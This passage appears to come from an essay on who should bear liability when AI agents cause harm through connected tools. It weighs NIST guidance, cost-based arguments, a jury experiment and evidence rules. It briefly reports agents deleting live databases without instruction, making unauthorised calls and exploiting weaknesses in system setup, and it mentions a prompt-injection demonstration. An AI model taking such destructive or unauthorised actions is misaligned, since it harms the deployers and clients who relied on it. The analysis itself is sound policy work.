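While the law is unsettled, government guidance may influence what courts expect of a careful company. NIST launched an initiative on agent standards in February 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST asked companies how they identify agents and what support they see for MCP. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) continued a NIST series on the subject in October.

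NIST has also written that API keys are "notorious" for granting too much access and that companies can already issue tightly scoped tokens. A vendor that offers only full-access keys therefore can't easily defend itself against liability by arguing that nothing better was available. NIST adds that modern login systems don't solve the problem by themselves, because companies often give broad permissions to whole groups of users.

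The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, reports that six national agencies also named excessive access as a primary risk of agents in joint security guidance in May.

In October, NIST, NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA set out ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but may also apply to those that deploy them. The document advises giving agents only the access they need and assuming that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses in how people have set up a system. A deployer who followed that advice wouldn't assume a key was safe just because it was in an unrelated file.

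The document also distinguishes actions that nobody instructed from actions that an attacker caused through prompt injection, which is useful when several companies are arguing over a loss. The PocketOS deletion apparently belongs to the first group and the GitHub demonstration to the second.

None of this guidance is binding, but the law firm Pillsbury expects that NIST's work could influence what buyers require in contracts and how they vet vendors. A large customer may therefore demand narrow tokens from Billwright long before any court does.

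### Four candidates

There is a good argument for making each of the four main parties pay.

The vendor knows what its functions do, and one change to its code can protect every customer. Madden, writing for Prisma, argues that when agents wipe databases, the fault lies with the tools. He criticises database companies' traditional attitude to users, which he sums up as "that's your fault". But the vendor doesn't see what the user asked for and doesn't choose the model. If Billwright had to cover every mistaken cancellation, it might remove the tool, and customers might give their agents the website password instead.

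The host maker sees the whole session and can stop a call to any vendor. Yao and colleagues found that when a host had no approval step, the server asked the user in only 3.3% of pairings, so whether the user is asked usually depends on the host. But if host makers had to pay for harm whenever they failed to ask, they would have a reason to ask about everything, because each click on "approve" would help them blame the user. People would then give the prompts even less attention. Many hosts are also free projects with no money to pay claims.

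The deployer chose to use an agent, gave it credentials and benefits from its work. It also knows which data it must not lose and can keep a backup elsewhere. These facts justify holding it responsible for its choices, provided it understood them. Crane, for example, didn't know how much his token allowed. A small studio can't test a model or read a server's code before connecting it.

Only the model maker can fix the model, and doing so can reduce errors for everyone. Models can differ greatly, as Yao and colleagues' prompt injection tests showed. But a model maker can't know what thousands of vendors' functions do, or whether `INV-2041` is a duplicate, and it can't correct copies of a model that people have downloaded. A limited duty therefore seems more sensible than general liability. Model makers should publish how often their models make unauthorised calls, and pay if a model does much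 worse than they advertised.

### Should the cheapest preventer pay?

One way to choose among the four is to ask who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, including the value of users' time. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this idea in his work on accidents. Making that party pay for the harm gives it a reason to take the precaution, as long as the precaution costs less than the losses it prevents.

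Suppose a hosting company with 20,000 customers lets agents with a broad credential delete databases instantly. Agents mistakenly delete ten live databases a year at a cost of $30,000 each, or $300,000 in all. The table compares two precautions that would each prevent 80% of the losses. The figures are invented.

| Precaution | Who takes it | Cost per year | Losses prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| A week-long undo window on every route | The vendor | $60,000 | $240,000 |
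| An hour spent checking keys and outside backups | All 20,000 customers, at $50 each | $1,000,000 | $240,000 |

The vendor should pay for deletions that an undo window would have reversed, because it can prevent those losses for far less than its customers can. Each customer would spend $50 to avoid an average loss of $12, which makes sense only for those with unusually valuable data.

The vendor is even more responsible if it knew about the danger. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that AI developers should be treated as knowing about risks identified in their own logs or assessments. Similar reasoning would apply to Railway, whose staff knew about the instant deletion before PocketOS lost its database.

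If vendors paid for everything, customers might become careless with their keys. Having customers pay the first $1,000 or so would discourage that. Customers should also pay for any outage that an undo window couldn't have prevented.

When a host never prompts users for approval, responsibility depends partly on what the vendor has done. Suppose users of one host send 100,000 invoice cancellations a month. Reading a prompt for each would take five seconds, or about 139 hours a month, which costs $4,170 at $30 an hour. If 0.5% of the calls are wrong and people catch 14% of those, roughly the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command, the prompts would stop 70 mistakes a month.

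By Billwright's earlier figures, a wrong cancellation costs an average of $240 without an undo window, so the prompts save $16,800 and are worth having. With a 30-day window, a mistake costs about $30 including repairs, so the prompts save only $2,100, half of what they cost.

If a host doesn't ask the user before forwarding a call that can do lasting harm, the host's maker should pay for the damage. The maker can't blame the vendor for leaving the tool unlabelled, because under MCP, hosts should assume that an unlabelled tool may be destructive. If the vendor wrongly labelled the tool as safe, the vendor should pay instead.

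Billwright should also share the loss if it lets an agent change the payout account without checking the request itself. It knows that many hosts never prompt the user for approval. Such requests are rare, so Billwright can easily hold them until someone approves them on its website. If the studio's own developer built the agent with an SDK, the studio takes the host maker's place and should have turned approval on.

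If a user switched the prompts off, the user seems to be the one who should pay for the harm, because leaving them on looks like the easiest precaution. *Operational Agency* supports this to some extent, arguing that a developer may escape liability when a user deliberately gets around strong and reasonable safeguards, although this defence has limits.

That argument depends on the safeguards being reasonable. If a host interrupts its users hundreds of times in a session, many will predictably turn the prompts off, and those who leave them on will lose hours of work. The host's maker could have prevented the problem more easily than the user by prompting only for risky calls, so it should share the loss. If the host asked only a few times a day and clearly explained the danger, a user who turned the prompts off should bear the whole loss.

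Billwright's own approval step for refunds should still apply, and Billwright should pay if it doesn't.

### Clients who never chose an agent

These rules divide a loss among parties that chose to deal with one another, but the studio's clients made no such choice. If an agent leaks their bank details, they shouldn't have to work out which of four companies could have prevented the leak most easily.

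They may also lose out if people blame the AI. In an experiment reported in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 199 Americans acted as jurors. Each read two of four invented cases, one of which involved data loss, and divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that supplied the AI and the AI itself. About 36% assigned some blame to the AI. They then learned that it couldn't legally be at fault and had to divide the blame again. Some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the cases where someone had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers counted.

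Even a small shift in blame can reduce what a client recovers. If he loses $10,000 and a jury moves 5% of the fault to him, he gets $500 less in most states and nothing in the few that bar claims by anyone partly at fault. The study's participants were online volunteers who didn't deliberate with one another, so real juries might behave differently.

Nguyen and colleagues propose "joint and several liability" for those who supply or use generative AI without reasonable care. A victim could collect full compensation from any one of them, minus any share due to the victim's own fault, and that party could then seek contributions from the others. The EU's Directive already has a similar rule for manufacturers. Colorado's 2026 law instead divides fault between developers and deployers when automated decisions lead to discrimination claims.

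Joint liability can be harsh on a company that was only slightly at fault if the others can't pay. The proposal limits it to companies that were careless, which makes this more acceptable. Without joint liability, the client, who had no control over the agent, would bear whatever a bankrupt host maker couldn't pay.

### Who has to prove what happened?

Dividing fault requires evidence. If an agent has been using the bookkeeper's login, no one can tell from the logs which of them acted. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, calls this problem an "accountability vacuum".

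Each party also holds only part of the record. Only the studio, for example, knows what it told the bookkeeper about using the agent. A party that could easily have kept a record, or that refuses to produce one, should lose the benefit of the doubt. The EU's Directive applies part of this idea by presuming a product is defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence. Billwright could show when someone else made the mistake if it gave each agent its own identity and kept the approvals it received.
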